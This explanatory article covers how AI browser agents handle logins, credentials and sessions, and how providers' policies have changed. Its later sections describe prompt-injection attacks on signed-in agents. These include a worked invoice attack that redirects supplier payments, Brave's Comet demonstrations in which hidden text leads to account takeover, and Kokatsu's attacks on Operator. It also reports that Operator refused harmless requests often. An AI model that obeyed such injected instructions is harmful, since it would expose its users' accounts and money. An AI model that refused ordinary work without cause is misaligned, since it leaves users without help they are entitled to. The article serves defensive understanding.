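# Why AI providers restrict agents from logging into services, and what the restrictions cost

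## What happens when an AI agent reaches a login page?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a browser or a desktop through the same interface a person uses. It receives screenshots and sends back clicks and keystrokes, or short programs that perform them. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (the providers) supply the models, and other people and firms (the developers) build agents on them.

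Much of the work people want to give an agent requires logging in. Since 2025, providers have handled logins in several ways. Some products refused to log in at all. Others stopped and let the user log in (a hand-off), or asked the user for approval and then logged in (a confirmation). Others let the agent log in but warned of the risk. The rules differ between products of the same company and changed several times in 2025 and 2026, so a description of a rule needs to include its date and the product it applies to.

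A small firm that buys from a dozen suppliers might have someone sign in to each supplier's portal every month, download the new invoices and record them in the firm's accounting software. The work is repetitive and easy to describe, which makes it an obvious candidate for an agent. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a help page for the browser that ChatGPT runs on a remote computer, lists reconciling invoices and updating accounting records as one of its suggested tasks (as of November 2026). Almost all of this work happens inside somebody's account. Reading invoices in a portal is fairly harmless, but an agent that changes the accounting records can do more damage.

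### The agent loop

The model never touches the browser. Between the two sits the harness, ordinary software that carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. In its June 2026 guide for developers, OpenAI's *Computer use*, OpenAI likened the harness to "the hands on the keyboard and mouse". At a supplier's portal the exchange runs roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model the task, together with the kinds of action it is able to perform.
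2. The model requests a screenshot. The harness captures one and returns it, and the image shows two empty boxes and a "Sign in" button.
3. The model requests a click at a position in the image, measured in pixels, and then requests that the harness type the user name.
4. The harness turns both requests into real mouse and keyboard input, then returns a fresh screenshot.
5. The cycle repeats until the model requests no more actions.

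Anthropic calls this the agent loop. As of October 2026, *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's guide for developers, lists 17 actions the model can take, including clicking, scrolling, typing and zooming in on small print. The model can request several actions at once, and the harness runs them in order, stopping at the first failure. A whole login (click, user name, Tab, password, Enter) therefore fits into one response. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends a variant in which the model writes a script and the harness runs it. A login takes only a few lines of that script.

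The browser stores login sessions separately from the model's conversation history. OpenAI warns that continuing a conversation does not restore a browser session or a login. If a harness closes the browser after the third supplier, the agent is signed out, even though the conversation history still shows a successful login.

### Where a typed password travels

Anthropic advises developers who need the model to log in to put the user name and password in the prompt, inside labelled tags. In the same passage, it warns that working in applications that require a login raises the risk of harm from hostile content. Suppose the developer of the invoice agent follows the advice.

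The password is now part of the model's context, the text and images that the model works from. In Anthropic's sample loop, the harness adds each response to the history and resends the whole history at the next turn, so a run of ten turns sends the password to the provider ten times. When the model reaches the password box, it writes a second copy of the password, because its request for a typing action contains the literal text to type.

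The sample code creates more copies of the password if the developer leaves it unchanged. The example typing function returns the word "typed" followed by the text, and the harness passes that result back to the model, although Anthropic notes that a plain "OK" is enough. A logging function that Anthropic suggests for troubleshooting records the parameters of every action. OpenAI's sample for the script variant prints each script, including any password in it, on the developer's terminal for approval. These are teaching examples, and a careful developer would remove the secrets, but many projects start from sample code.

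Screenshots expose less. A password box normally shows dots, so a screenshot reveals the password only if the page's "show password" option is on or the agent misclicked and typed the password into the username box. One-time codes, however, often appear as plain digits.

How long the copies last depends on who holds them. Anthropic says a session's screenshots and keystrokes stay in the developer's environment. It processes them during each request and applies its general retention rules to the request itself. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default, or longer where the law or a safety need requires it. Customers with OpenAI's approval can keep their content out of these logs. OpenAI's main interface for agents also stores response data for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. A developer's third-party monitoring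 service may hold copies too. According to Sentry's *Data Privacy*, the agent integrations in its monitoring service collect prompts and the arguments of each action by default.

A supplier's password, needed for about a second at one form, can end up in the records of the developer, the provider and a monitoring vendor even without an attack. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users never to paste a password into the conversation, and to enter it instead in a separate sign-in form whose contents the model does not receive. This is the reverse of Anthropic's advice to developers. The two companies are addressing different people using different interfaces, but the difference in advice matters a good deal to the password's owner.

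### Passwords, second factors, sessions and tokens

A password is a credential, a secret that proves identity. NIST, the US standards institute, classes it as "something you know", and anyone else who learns it can use it. Many websites therefore ask for a second factor, often a one-time code sent to the user's phone. The code stops a thief who has only the password, but it also stops an agent running unattended, because nobody is looking at the phone. A second factor does not protect against all phishing. *Guidance to developers affected by our effort to block less secure browsers* (Agerup, 2020) describes attackers who relay the login between the user and Google and in some cases capture both the password and the second factor.

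Once the login succeeds, neither secret is needed for a while. The website issues a new one, the session secret, which the browser sends with each later request. NIST's *Session Management*, part of its July 2025 digital identity guidelines, describes browser cookies as the predominant way to do this. The session ends when the user logs out, after a set period of inactivity, or when an overall time limit runs out. Anyone who has a copy of an ordinary session cookie can use it, but NIST points to newer methods that tie the session to a cryptographic key, so that a copied cookie is useless without the key.

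In the invoice task, if the bookkeeper types the password during a hand-off, the model never receives it, which is a real benefit. But once logged in, the agent can do everything it could have done if it had typed the password itself, including changing a delivery address or a bank account number. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, the session also stays available for future tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

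An access token is narrower. It comes from OAuth, the standard for granting an application access to an account without giving it the password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, set out what goes wrong when people share passwords with applications:

- The application has to store the password, typically in clear text.
- It gets far more access than it needs, with no limit on how long.
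- The owner cannot shut out one application without changing the password and shutting out all of them.
- A break-in at any one application exposes the password and everything behind it.

Under OAuth, the user signs in directly with a server that the service trusts, and the application receives a token with a stated scope and lifetime. In Hardt's example, a printing service can fetch a customer's photographs from a photo-sharing site without receiving her password. Similarly, a token could let an agent read invoices for an hour and do nothing else. An agent holding only that token could not redirect a payment, even if it came across instructions to do so.

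That only works if the supplier has built the necessary server and offers a scope that narrow, and a small supplier may well have done neither. Tokens can also stay valid long after the user's session has ended, as NIST cautions, so logging out of the portal may not cut the agent off. Larger services have still been pushing applications towards tokens. Google, for example, set January 2025 as the date it would begin ending support for applications that sign in to its Workspace business accounts with only a user name and password.

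### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text or imagery in the content an agent reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. It is possible because the model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page in the same context and has to work out which instructions to follow. Anthropic acknowledges that its model, Claude, sometimes follows commands found in a page or an image even when they conflict with the user's. The attack may be a line of extra instructions on a page or, in a form OpenAI describes, part of the interface made to look like a message from the user or the system. In the invoice task, it could be a sentence in a PDF invoice telling the agent to open the account settings and replace the contact email, which the agent could do only if it were signed in. Anthropic automatically checks screenshots for such content but tells developers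 to keep their other precautions in place.

### Where a login can stop

If the invoice run stops at a supplier's login page, the cause may be the model, the provider's product, the developer's harness or the website, and each needs a different fix.

A model can decline to log in because it was trained to. OpenAI's *Operator system card*, published in January 2025 for an early browsing agent, described refusals of high-risk tasks and confirmation prompts before critical actions, and separated the safeguards in the model from those in the product. A refusal by the model is easy to miss because the harness receives a sentence instead of an action. Anthropic's sample loop ends whenever a response contains no actions, on the assumption that the task is complete. The loop therefore ends the same way whether the model writes "I need you to sign in" or "all invoices downloaded", and the developer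 has to read the text to tell the difference. OpenAI tells developers to check the final output for a request for help.

A provider's product can prevent an agent from logging in even if the model is able to. According to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the cloud browser accepted no credentials and stopped if a site required sign-in. Yet a month earlier, OpenAI had told developers that an agent could log in to a site the user had asked it to visit, without asking again, if the user's first prompt explicitly allowed it. OpenAI removed this product restriction when it added a sign-in form, which Notebookcheck dates to 25 August.

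Developers can add their own checks in the harness, which can limit the agent to a list of permitted sites, pause for approval or give the user control. OpenAI insists that it should, since "the model's request to act is not user permission". When a response groups several actions, a harness that asks for approval only after each response may ask after the login has already gone through, so Anthropic wants the check before each action. Scripts are harder to check because one script can perform many actions, so the developer has to build the limits into the environment that runs it. A harness can also end a login by accident if it limits the number of turns. Anthropic's sample loop allows ten turns by default and OpenAI's allows twenty, and a task involving a dozen supplier portals could easily use up either.

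The website may also stop an agent from logging in. Google might block sign-ins from a browser controlled by software rather than a person, according to its *Sign in with a supported browser*. Other sites present a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, or block automated traffic outright.

Users do not always recognize whether the AI provider or the website is blocking a login. In *OpenAI Agent cannot login to google*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, several people report that the agent cannot sign in to their Google accounts, and most of them treat this as OpenAI's failure. One is surprised that OpenAI would make a selling point of something that "only works in the demo". Only one commenter attributes the problem to Google, saying that its bot detection is blocking the company that supplies the agent's browser. The commenter cites no evidence and suggests trying again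 or running a Google search first, but a later post reports the same problem. Still, the explanation fits Google's published policy, and nobody in the thread offers a better one.

OpenAI says the same about its cloud browser in general, writing that blocks on automated browsers are "set by the website, not by ChatGPT". The company has an obvious interest in saying so, and it concedes on the same page that a task may also fail because ChatGPT does not support a sign-in step or restricts an action. OpenAI now signs the cloud browser's requests so that a website can verify where they come from and choose to admit them, according to its *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*.

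A second undated thread, *Automated testing doesn't work with Google oAuth*, comes from the forum of Replit, a service for building software with AI. A user had asked Replit's agent to test an application that relies on Google sign-in. The agent handed the login over to the user, as intended, but after the user typed in an email address, Google's next screen reported an unsupported browser. Another user called this a bug that needed fixing. Two short threads cannot show how common the problem is, but the Replit case shows that a login can fail even after the agent hands it to a person, because Google rejected the browser.

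## Which logins do OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allow?

As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have at least one product that lets an agent work in a signed-in account. Blocking logins outright is now one of several policies. OpenAI blocked logins in the ChatGPT cloud browser for less than two months.

A provider can forbid its agent to type passwords and still let it work in every account the user has already logged into. Many of the rules look contradictory unless one separates typing a password from using an existing session. Enforcement also differs between consumer products and the API (the interface through which developers' own software calls the model). In a consumer product, the provider writes the rule and builds the software around the model. Developers who use the API get the model and some written guidance, and what the agent can do depends largely on the software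 they build around it.

### OpenAI's consumer products

OpenAI released Operator to US Pro subscribers on 23 January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the model behind it sought the user's confirmation for sensitive steps such as entering login details or answering a CAPTCHA. In practice, the user took over the browser and typed the details, though OpenAI called this "confirmation".

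Other limits depended on the site. Operator declined banking transactions and could not open sites on a blocklist, which included many gambling sites. On email sites it worked only in "watch mode", which OpenAI said paused it whenever the user became inactive or left the page. A bookkeeper could have signed in to a supplier's portal and left Operator to work there, but she would have had to stay and watch while it collected invoices from her email.

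The model could log in by itself. In a safety test before adding safeguards, OpenAI gave the model an email address and password for a DNA supplier's website in the prompt and asked it to reach the file-upload step of an order. The model succeeded in all ten attempts. The test covered only one website, but the result suggests that OpenAI handed logins to the user as a matter of policy rather than because the model couldn't manage them.

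ChatGPT agent, which absorbed Operator in July 2025, kept the hand-off. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the agent paused at a login, the user took control of the remote browser, and ChatGPT captured no screenshots until the user gave control back. The agent sometimes then had to re-establish the run or ask the user to take over again. Cookies persisted, so a later task could start already signed in. Users could also set a task to repeat every day, week or month, but a monthly invoice run would have needed the bookkeeper to log in again to every portal whose session had expired. OpenAI has since withdrawn the product.

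The agent in Atlas, the web browser that OpenAI launched in October 2025, worked in the user's own browsing session. It could use any site the user had already signed in to, so it often didn't need the user to log in. OpenAI also offered a logged-out mode, in which the agent ignored existing cookies and signed in to an account only with the user's specific approval. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, this mode was meant to make it harder for an attacker who got past the safeguards to reach the user's data or act as the user.

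OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* lists further limits that applied even in the logged-in mode. On some sensitive sites, such as bank websites, the agent paused to make sure the user was watching. It could not run code in the browser, install extensions or download files. The download limit would have kept the agent from finishing the invoice task, since it could open an invoice in a supplier's portal and read the amount but could not save the document.

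OpenAI then scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its browsing features into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser*. The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, the version of ChatGPT for longer tasks, arrived in July with OpenAI's strictest rule yet, which stopped a task if a site required sign-in. OpenAI also ruled out autofill, password managers and payments, and cookies from earlier browsing did not sign the agent in. If a task needed private information, ChatGPT was to get it from a connected app. For instance, it could find a parcel's details in a connected email account and then look up the parcel on a public tracking page.

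OpenAI's consumer rules therefore did not loosen steadily. In July 2026 a ChatGPT user could do less with a login in the new cloud browser than an Operator user could eighteen months earlier. One plausible explanation is that the cloud browser keeps working after the user closes the computer, when nobody may be watching. OpenAI said the restriction applied "at launch", which suggested that it would not last.

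On 25 August, OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) that ChatGPT Work, which had refused every login a few weeks earlier, could now complete tasks on "some websites" that require signing in. The feature is for Plus and Pro subscribers, and the suggested tasks include sensitive ones, such as filling out passport renewal forms and checking the price of blood tests through an insurance portal. The agent still hands over the login, with the user entering the password in a separate form or a password manager supplying it, but the agent can now continue the task afterwards.

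By November 2026 OpenAI had added permissions for individual sites. By default ChatGPT asks before visiting a new website. The user can instead have ChatGPT review each address and ask only about those that seem unsafe, or can allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Permission to visit a site does not cover what the agent does there, and ChatGPT still has to ask before making a payment or taking another step that is hard to reverse. Unlike Atlas, the cloud browser does not use the sign-ins on the user's device, so the bookkeeper would have to sign in to each of the dozen suppliers' sites, and again whenever a session expired.

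### OpenAI's rules for developers

OpenAI gave selected developers access to Operator's model in March 2025 and explained why this was riskier than the consumer product. Developers could rewrite the system message, the standing instructions that come before the user's request, which gave them more ways to bypass the model's restrictions. An agent running outside a browser could do more damage if it followed a hostile instruction. People could also use the model for spam and fraud on a larger scale. OpenAI kept some of Operator's safety checks and told developers that their careful oversight remained essential.

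The guidance for current models, as it stood on 5 December 2026, is more permissive about logins than this history might suggest. OpenAI sorts risky actions into three levels:

- The user has to take over for the final step of a password change, and to get past a safety barrier such as a browser's warning about an insecure connection.
- The agent has to ask immediately before acting, every time, if it is about to solve a CAPTCHA, change account permissions or sharing settings, or create lasting access such as an API key. Deleting data, sending messages and confirming payments are at the same level.
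- Approval in the user's first prompt is enough for logging in to a site that the user asked to visit. Uploading a file and accepting a browser's permission request are also at this level.

Logging in therefore carries the same requirement as renaming a file. OpenAI doesn't explain the principle behind the ranking, but it seems to depend partly on how long an action's effects last. A session expires, whereas a new password or API key can let somebody into the account long after the task is over.

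If the user's approval is missing or unclear, OpenAI's agent has to ask right before it logs in. OpenAI also classes passwords and one-time codes as sensitive data and treats typing them into a form as sending them to a third party, which requires narrow and specific consent. The agent may use only values that the user has provided or authorized, and it must never guess one. "Get this month's invoices" would probably not qualify as approval for a login, but "Sign in to these twelve portals with the logins I have supplied and download the November invoices" would.

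Even with the second prompt, OpenAI's rules would let the invoice run finish unattended only in a month when no supplier's site interrupted it. If a site shows a CAPTCHA, the agent has to ask before solving it. If a password has expired, the bookkeeper has to complete the change herself. The run would also stop if a site sent a one-time code to her phone.

OpenAI accepts permission only from the user, so an instruction in a PDF invoice to sign in to a "new payment portal" does not count as permission. Developers can interrupt the user less often by combining several well-defined steps in one question. A harness could therefore request permission once for all twelve logins, but it should not include later steps that are still unclear.

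OpenAI's guidance also advises developers to keep a human in the loop for "authenticated flows", which could cover everything an agent does after signing in. This is compatible with prior approval if a person only has to be available, without approving each login as it happens, but not if a person has to be present throughout, because prior approval would then save no time. The developer has to choose between these readings and build the controls. OpenAI supplies wording to put in the model's instructions but warns that such wording does not replace checks in the harness.

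None of the three levels includes account creation by name. The closest rule requires the agent to ask before submitting something or otherwise representing the user to a third party, which would cover most registration forms. Anthropic and Google both treat account creation separately.

### Anthropic's advice to developers

As of October 2026, Anthropic's guide to the computer use tool lists precautions for developers to consider, including not giving the model sensitive data "such as account login information, to prevent information theft". In the same guide, Anthropic explains how to put a user name and password in the prompt, as described earlier, and asks developers to read its advice on prompt injection first.

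The two passages do not strictly contradict each other, since the first is a general precaution and the second begins with "if you need the model to log in". But the guide has no criteria for when a login is justified, and the passage on logins contains no instruction to get the user's approval for each one. OpenAI's guidance, by contrast, has detailed rules on what the user must have approved, and those rules do not recommend a place in the prompt for the password.

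Anthropic gives more usable advice for a second tool, which works only inside web pages. If a task requires a logged-in session, Anthropic's *Browser use tool* recommends a dedicated account with few privileges, plus human confirmation for actions that change the account. For the invoice task, the firm could ask each supplier for a second login that can view invoices but cannot edit delivery addresses or bank details. An attacker who stole that password or took control of the agent would gain little. This works only if the supplier offers such a role, and it helps less with the accounting software, where the agent needs write access and the firm would have to rely mainly on human confirmation.

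Other precautions affect logins indirectly. Anthropic suggests asking a person to confirm anything that requires affirmative consent, such as accepting cookies or agreeing to terms of service, which people often have to do when they first sign in to a portal. It also says developers should tell users about the risks and get their consent before turning on computer use. Anthropic says it has limited Claude's ability to create accounts on social media and communications platforms, out of concern that Claude might impersonate a person. This limit is much narrower than the rule in Anthropic's browser extension.

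### Claude in Chrome and Cowork

Claude in Chrome is an extension that lets Claude operate the user's own Chrome browser. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome* introduced it in August 2025 as a pilot with 1,000 Max plan subscribers, and a year later it was available on every paid plan. The extension can use the accounts the user is already signed in to in that browser, so the rules on passwords apply only when it reaches a login page.

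Anthropic's rules on entering sensitive data are unclear. In August 2026, its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* listed "inputting potentially sensitive information into websites" among the actions that need the user's explicit permission in every mode. In November, *Use Claude in Chrome safely* listed inputting sensitive data among the actions Claude is prohibited from taking. But the same article also describes a confirmation before Claude enters sensitive information, which would be unnecessary if the ban were complete. Anthropic may have tightened the rule and left some old wording in place, or it may be referring to different kinds of data. It doesn't define "sensitive" in either article, whereas OpenAI names passwords and one-time codes.

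Claude's permission modes let users approve each action, have Claude screen its own actions and stop when one looks unsafe, or skip approvals altogether. Anthropic says that in the last mode Claude does not pause to ask and nothing checks its actions automatically. It is unclear how this fits with a rule that requires explicit permission in every mode.

An early user's experience also differed from the stricter wording. TechRadar's *I tried the new Claude in Chrome extension* reports that Claude asked for permissions when the workflow began, then worked across many tabs without supervision of "even the password submissions". Chrome may have filled in saved passwords, so that Claude only pressed the button. This was one person's experience with one version of the extension, but it is a reason not to assume that Claude in Chrome will always stop at a login page.

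Anthropic makes one clear exception to the ban on sensitive data. If the user connects the password manager 1Password, Claude can request a login, which 1Password fills in without showing Claude the password. As of July 2026, Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* described this as a beta for the Mac version of its desktop app. The user must approve each request with a fingerprint or another biometric check, so somebody has to be at the computer.

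Under Anthropic's August list, Claude in Chrome may not create accounts, make purchases or permanently delete files, even with permission. If a new supplier requires the firm to register before viewing invoices, a person has to create the account. Anthropic also bars Claude from bypassing CAPTCHAs, but OpenAI lets developers' agents do this once the user agrees.

Anthropic relies mostly on advice for sensitive sites. Its Claude in Chrome extension blocks adult and piracy sites and asks before opening financial ones. Anthropic also strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, handle contracts, process medical information or enter work accounts that hold sensitive company data. That last category plausibly includes a firm's accounting software, yet OpenAI gives reconciling invoices in accounting software as an example use of its cloud browser. Neither company would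 stop a bookkeeper from using its agent for this task.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer tasks, has a browser built into its desktop app. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes two ways to give Claude access to an account. The user can sign in directly or import cookies from another browser, which carries over existing sessions without typing any passwords. Either way, Claude can still use the login in later Cowork sessions on the same computer.

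eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks* presents this as a move towards choosing, site by site, which accounts an agent may enter. That is fair as a comparison with an extension that works inside an already open browser. The default setting weakens the point, however. When the import list appears, every site on it is already selected, and the user has to clear the unwanted ones. Anthropic labels banking, email and sign-in provider sites and puts them at the top, which should catch the worst oversights, but somebody who clicks straight through will hand over every session on the list. The owner of a business workspace can turn cookie import off, although employees can still sign in to sites directly.

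Cowork can also run scheduled tasks while the user is away, as a monthly invoice run would require. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* (as of October 2026) does not forbid scheduled tasks from using signed-in sites, but it recommends starting with low-risk work such as summaries. It advises against scheduling anything that opens sensitive files, sends messages or is hard to undo. Downloading invoices might fit this advice, but recording them in the accounts might not. For tasks that involve sensitive accounts or sites, Anthropic recommends the mode in which the user approves each step, so the user has to be present.

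Claude may also reach accounts by operating the user's whole desktop, including the browser, when no other tool fits the task. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* describes this feature as a beta for individual paid plans. Claude asks before using each application, but Anthropic warns that the feature lacks the permission checks on Cowork's other tools. If Claude clicks a link in an approved application, the link opens even when it leads to one the user hasn't approved. Anthropic suggests blocking banking and healthcare apps in advance.

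### Google's API and Chrome

Google leaves more of the policy to the developer. As of October 2026, its Gemini API can attach a safety decision to each action the model proposes, marking it as allowed, blocked or needing the user's confirmation. Google expects the developer's harness to act on that decision, but its basic sample code for carrying out actions does not check it, so a developer who starts from that code has to add the check.

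Developers can adjust these decisions through built-in policy categories, which include account creation but not logging in. Google's sample instruction to the model fills this gap by requiring the user's confirmation before any login. Read literally, it is stricter than OpenAI's guidance, under which a sufficiently clear first prompt is enough permission to log in.

The safety decision is more dependable than an instruction. It comes from a separate system and reaches the harness as a labelled value, which ordinary software can act on without interpreting any text. An instruction works only if the developer includes it and the model follows it. Google scans screenshots for prompt injection only if the developer turns the feature on, while Anthropic scans them unless the developer opts out. A Gemini agent with the default settings may therefore enter an account with fewer checks than Google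 offers.

In Chrome, where Google controls the whole product, the user must give the agent permission to sign in to each site. This policy is similar to the sample instruction for developers. The invoice task would require a separate permission for each supplier.

### Reasons the providers give

OpenAI set out its reasoning most fully for Operator. It grouped the risks by source: harmful requests from users, mistakes by the model, and hostile websites. It then rated actions by how much harm they could do and how easy they were to reverse. OpenAI barred Operator from a few tasks, such as buying or selling stocks, and required human oversight for many others. It described the first release as deliberately cautious and acknowledged that Operator refused harmless requests much more often than OpenAI's ordinary chat model did.

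In a test without safeguards, the model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient, a medication reminder with the wrong date and the wrong item in a food order. An agent would normally make these mistakes inside somebody's account, so they support caution about what happens after a login more than about the login page itself.

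OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90 percent. On a separate set of 607 tasks, the model requested confirmation in 92 percent of the cases where it should have. These figures describe a model from January 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced it. They still help explain why OpenAI now tells developers to put the confirmation check in the harness rather than rely on the model to request it.

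Anthropic says the damage when something goes wrong depends almost entirely on what Claude can read and what it is allowed to do. A login expands both. The browser extension also raises a privacy concern, because Claude's screenshots capture everything visible in the tab it is using and become part of the conversation. Anthropic adds that the conversation is saved to the user's history and can be reopened on other devices. A supplier's bank details could end up in that history without any attack or mistake.

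OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, also leaves logging in to the user, but for a more practical reason. *Browser login* tells users to sign in manually and never give the model their credentials, because automated logins often trigger websites' anti-bot defences and can lock the account. The agent uses a separate browser profile by default, and should use the profile with the user's existing logins only when those logins matter and the user is at the computer to approve the connection.

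Of these reasons, password theft and account lockouts are specific to the login step. Mistakes, hostile pages and private data in screenshots are problems in any signed-in session, whoever typed the password. A separate sign-in form or a password manager can keep the password away from the model. Once a provider has one, blocking logins adds little protection, because the provider could address most of the remaining risks by limiting what the agent does after login. In line with this, OpenAI ended its block when it introduced its sign-in form, and Anthropic's exception for 1Password covers logins in which Claude never handles the password.

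The table classifies the policies by what happens when the agent needs to access an account. "Allow" means the agent can proceed without asking again at that moment.

| Product or interface | Date | Policy | Rule for logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | Hand-off | The user takes over the browser to enter login details |
| ChatGPT agent | From July 2025, since withdrawn | Hand-off | The user takes over; cookies persist for later tasks |
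| Atlas, logged-in mode | October 2025 to August 2026 | Allow | The agent uses accounts already open in the browser |
| Atlas, logged-out mode | October 2025 to August 2026 | Confirm | The agent enters an account only with specific approval |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | July 2026 | Refuse | The task stops if a site requires sign-in |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Since 25 August 2026 | Hand-off | The user signs in through a separate form; the session persists |
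| OpenAI API | December 2026 | Allow or confirm | Clear approval in the first prompt is enough; otherwise the agent asks |
| Claude API | October 2026 | Allow, with a warning | Anthropic advises against sharing logins but explains how to do it |
| Claude in Chrome, entering sensitive data | August 2026 | Confirm | Explicit permission in every mode |
| Claude in Chrome, entering sensitive data | November 2026 | Refuse | On the prohibited list, though the same article mentions a confirmation |
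| Claude in Chrome with 1Password | July 2026 | Confirm | The user approves each login |
| Cowork's built-in browser | November 2026 | Hand-off | The user signs in or imports cookies; logins persist |
| Gemini API, built-in categories | October 2026 | No specific rule | Account creation has a category; logging in does not |
| Gemini API, sample instruction | October 2026 | Confirm | The model asks before any login |
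| Chrome's agent | 2026 | Confirm | The user grants permission to sign in site by site |

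## How can a hostile web page exploit a signed-in agent?

An attacker can exploit a signed-in agent by stealing a secret, such as a password, a one-time code or a session cookie. The attacker can also get the agent to act in the account while it is signed in, without stealing a secret. Sign-in forms and hand-offs protect mainly against theft of secrets and do little to prevent misuse of the open session.

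### Stolen secrets

A password in a prompt can leak slowly, through the logs and screenshots that hold copies of it, but a hostile page can steal it faster. If the developer has put the supplier's password in the prompt, the page only has to get the model to type it into the wrong form. The page may imitate the supplier's sign-in screen or ask for the password as a supposed verification step.

A thief who has the password can use it from another computer at any time until the owner changes it, and can try it on other websites. But the thief may still need a second factor to log in, and the website may detect a login from an unfamiliar device.

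### Hijacked sessions

When an agent clicks "Save" in the accounting software, the browser sends a request with the session cookie attached. The software checks that the cookie is valid and saves the change. It can't detect whether the bookkeeper wanted the change, the model made a mistake or the model followed an instruction in an invoice. An attacker who plants such an instruction therefore needs no password. Two-factor authentication doesn't help either, because the user already passed that check at login and the request comes from the same browser.

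The attacker has less freedom than a password thief, because they can do only what the agent can do, and only while the model follows their instructions. But a few minutes may be enough to cause lasting harm. If the attacker gets the agent to change a supplier's bank details, for example, the new details stay in the records after the session ends. A credential broker, which fills in a login without showing the model the password, can prevent some password thefts, but it can't prevent this kind of change.

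Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which stops code on one website from reading another website's data. If a user is signed in to a bank in one tab and opens a malicious page in another, the malicious page's code cannot see the balance. But the policy restricts only the code in web pages. The user can still read a number on one site and type it into another, and security depends on the user knowing when not to.

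An agent reads the bank's page and the malicious page into the same context and, like that person, can type what it learned from one into the other. The malicious page can contain instructions for the agent to carry the data across, so its own code doesn't have to break the same-origin policy. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* called the policy "effectively useless" against such attacks. That is a fair description where the agent is concerned, although the policy still stops the page's own code from reading the bank's data.

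### An attack on the invoice task

Against the invoice agent, a prompt injection might go like this:

1. The attacker gets some text in front of the agent. Anyone who can send the firm an invoice can do this, and so can anyone who breaks into a supplier's portal.
2. The agent opens the invoice, as its task requires, and the text enters the model's context along with the user's request.
3. The model takes the text for part of the job. The text might present a change to the supplier's payment details as something to finish before recording the invoice.
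4. The model requests the necessary clicks and keystrokes, the harness carries them out, and the accounting software accepts them.
5. The agent returns to its list and reports that it has recorded all the invoices. The firm pays the next one into the attacker's account.

The third step is the hardest to prevent. Attackers once exploited databases in a similar way, by typing commands into web forms that the database then ran. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation between the user's request and the invoice. Training makes the model better at judging which parts to obey, but it can still judge wrongly.

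The attack works only if the agent reads content that an outsider can influence, has access to private data or to powers worth abusing, and can send something out or change something. The invoice agent meets all three conditions, and it can hardly avoid the first because suppliers write the invoices. A view-only login at a supplier's portal would stop the agent from changing anything there. It could still leak the firm's prices if it can open other websites, since filling in a form is enough to send data out.

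Anthropic acknowledges that every page, embedded document, advertisement and script a browser agent loads can carry malicious instructions. An agent that follows them can open web addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

### Demonstrations on real products

In July 2025, Chaikin and Sahib found that Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, passed part of a web page to its model without separating the page's text from the user's request. They then built a demonstration in which a user asked Comet to summarize a page and lost an account as a result. Both work on security and privacy at Brave, a browser company that was developing a competing agent at the time.

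The user opened a Reddit discussion in which one comment contained instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag, and clicked the button to summarize the page. Comet's assistant followed those instructions. It read the user's email address from their Perplexity account page and started a new login with it, which made Perplexity email a one-time code. Because the user was signed in to Gmail, the assistant could open the message and read the code. It then posted the address and the code as a reply on Reddit, where the attacker could read them and take over the Perplexity account.

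This attack involves both kinds of loss. The assistant used a live Gmail session, without needing the password, to obtain a new secret, the one-time code for a different account. The code offered no protection because the assistant could read the user's mail. The user had asked only for a summary of a public discussion, which required none of this access.

Perplexity first tried to fix the problem within two days of the report, but Brave found the fix incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that the vulnerability was fixed. Brave published a week later, then found that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack and reported it again.

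*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) described a second way to attack Comet, through its feature that let users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. Brave hid instructions in an image as faint blue text on a yellow background, which a person would hardly notice, but Comet extracted the text and its assistant acted on it. Filters that look for suspicious text in a page's code would have missed this. Fellou, another AI browser, resisted hidden text to some extent but followed instructions displayed openly on a page, even when the user only asked it to visit the page and not to summarize it.

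OpenAI's Operator had more protection. According to the slides of a talk by the security researcher Jun Kokatsu, it had at least three automatic checks. One looked for hostile instructions in the screenshot, one for websites unrelated to the conversation, and one for sensitive websites. In *Operating Operator*, Kokatsu looked for attacks that these checks were not designed to catch. Kokatsu disguised the attacks as routine interruptions that both people and agents have to deal with on the web, such as cookie notices and CAPTCHAs.

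In one demonstration, a page displayed the part of a Google sign-in box that showed the user's email address and presented it as a CAPTCHA. The same-origin policy stops the page from reading the box's contents, but Operator could see the address in its screenshot and typed it into the page as the answer. In another demonstration, a page got Operator to report a supposed error by sharing a web address that contained an OAuth sign-in code. Applications exchange these codes for access tokens, so a stolen code can expose an account without the password.

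The third demonstration is the most relevant to the hand-off. Any website can ask a browser to fill the whole screen, and the browser then shows a brief notice. Operator normally responded to the notice by leaving full-screen mode. When a more conspicuous pop-up appeared at the same time, Operator dealt with the pop-up but stayed in full-screen mode. The page could then draw a picture of a complete browser, with any address the attacker chose in the address bar, and Operator kept working inside the picture for the rest of the conversation.

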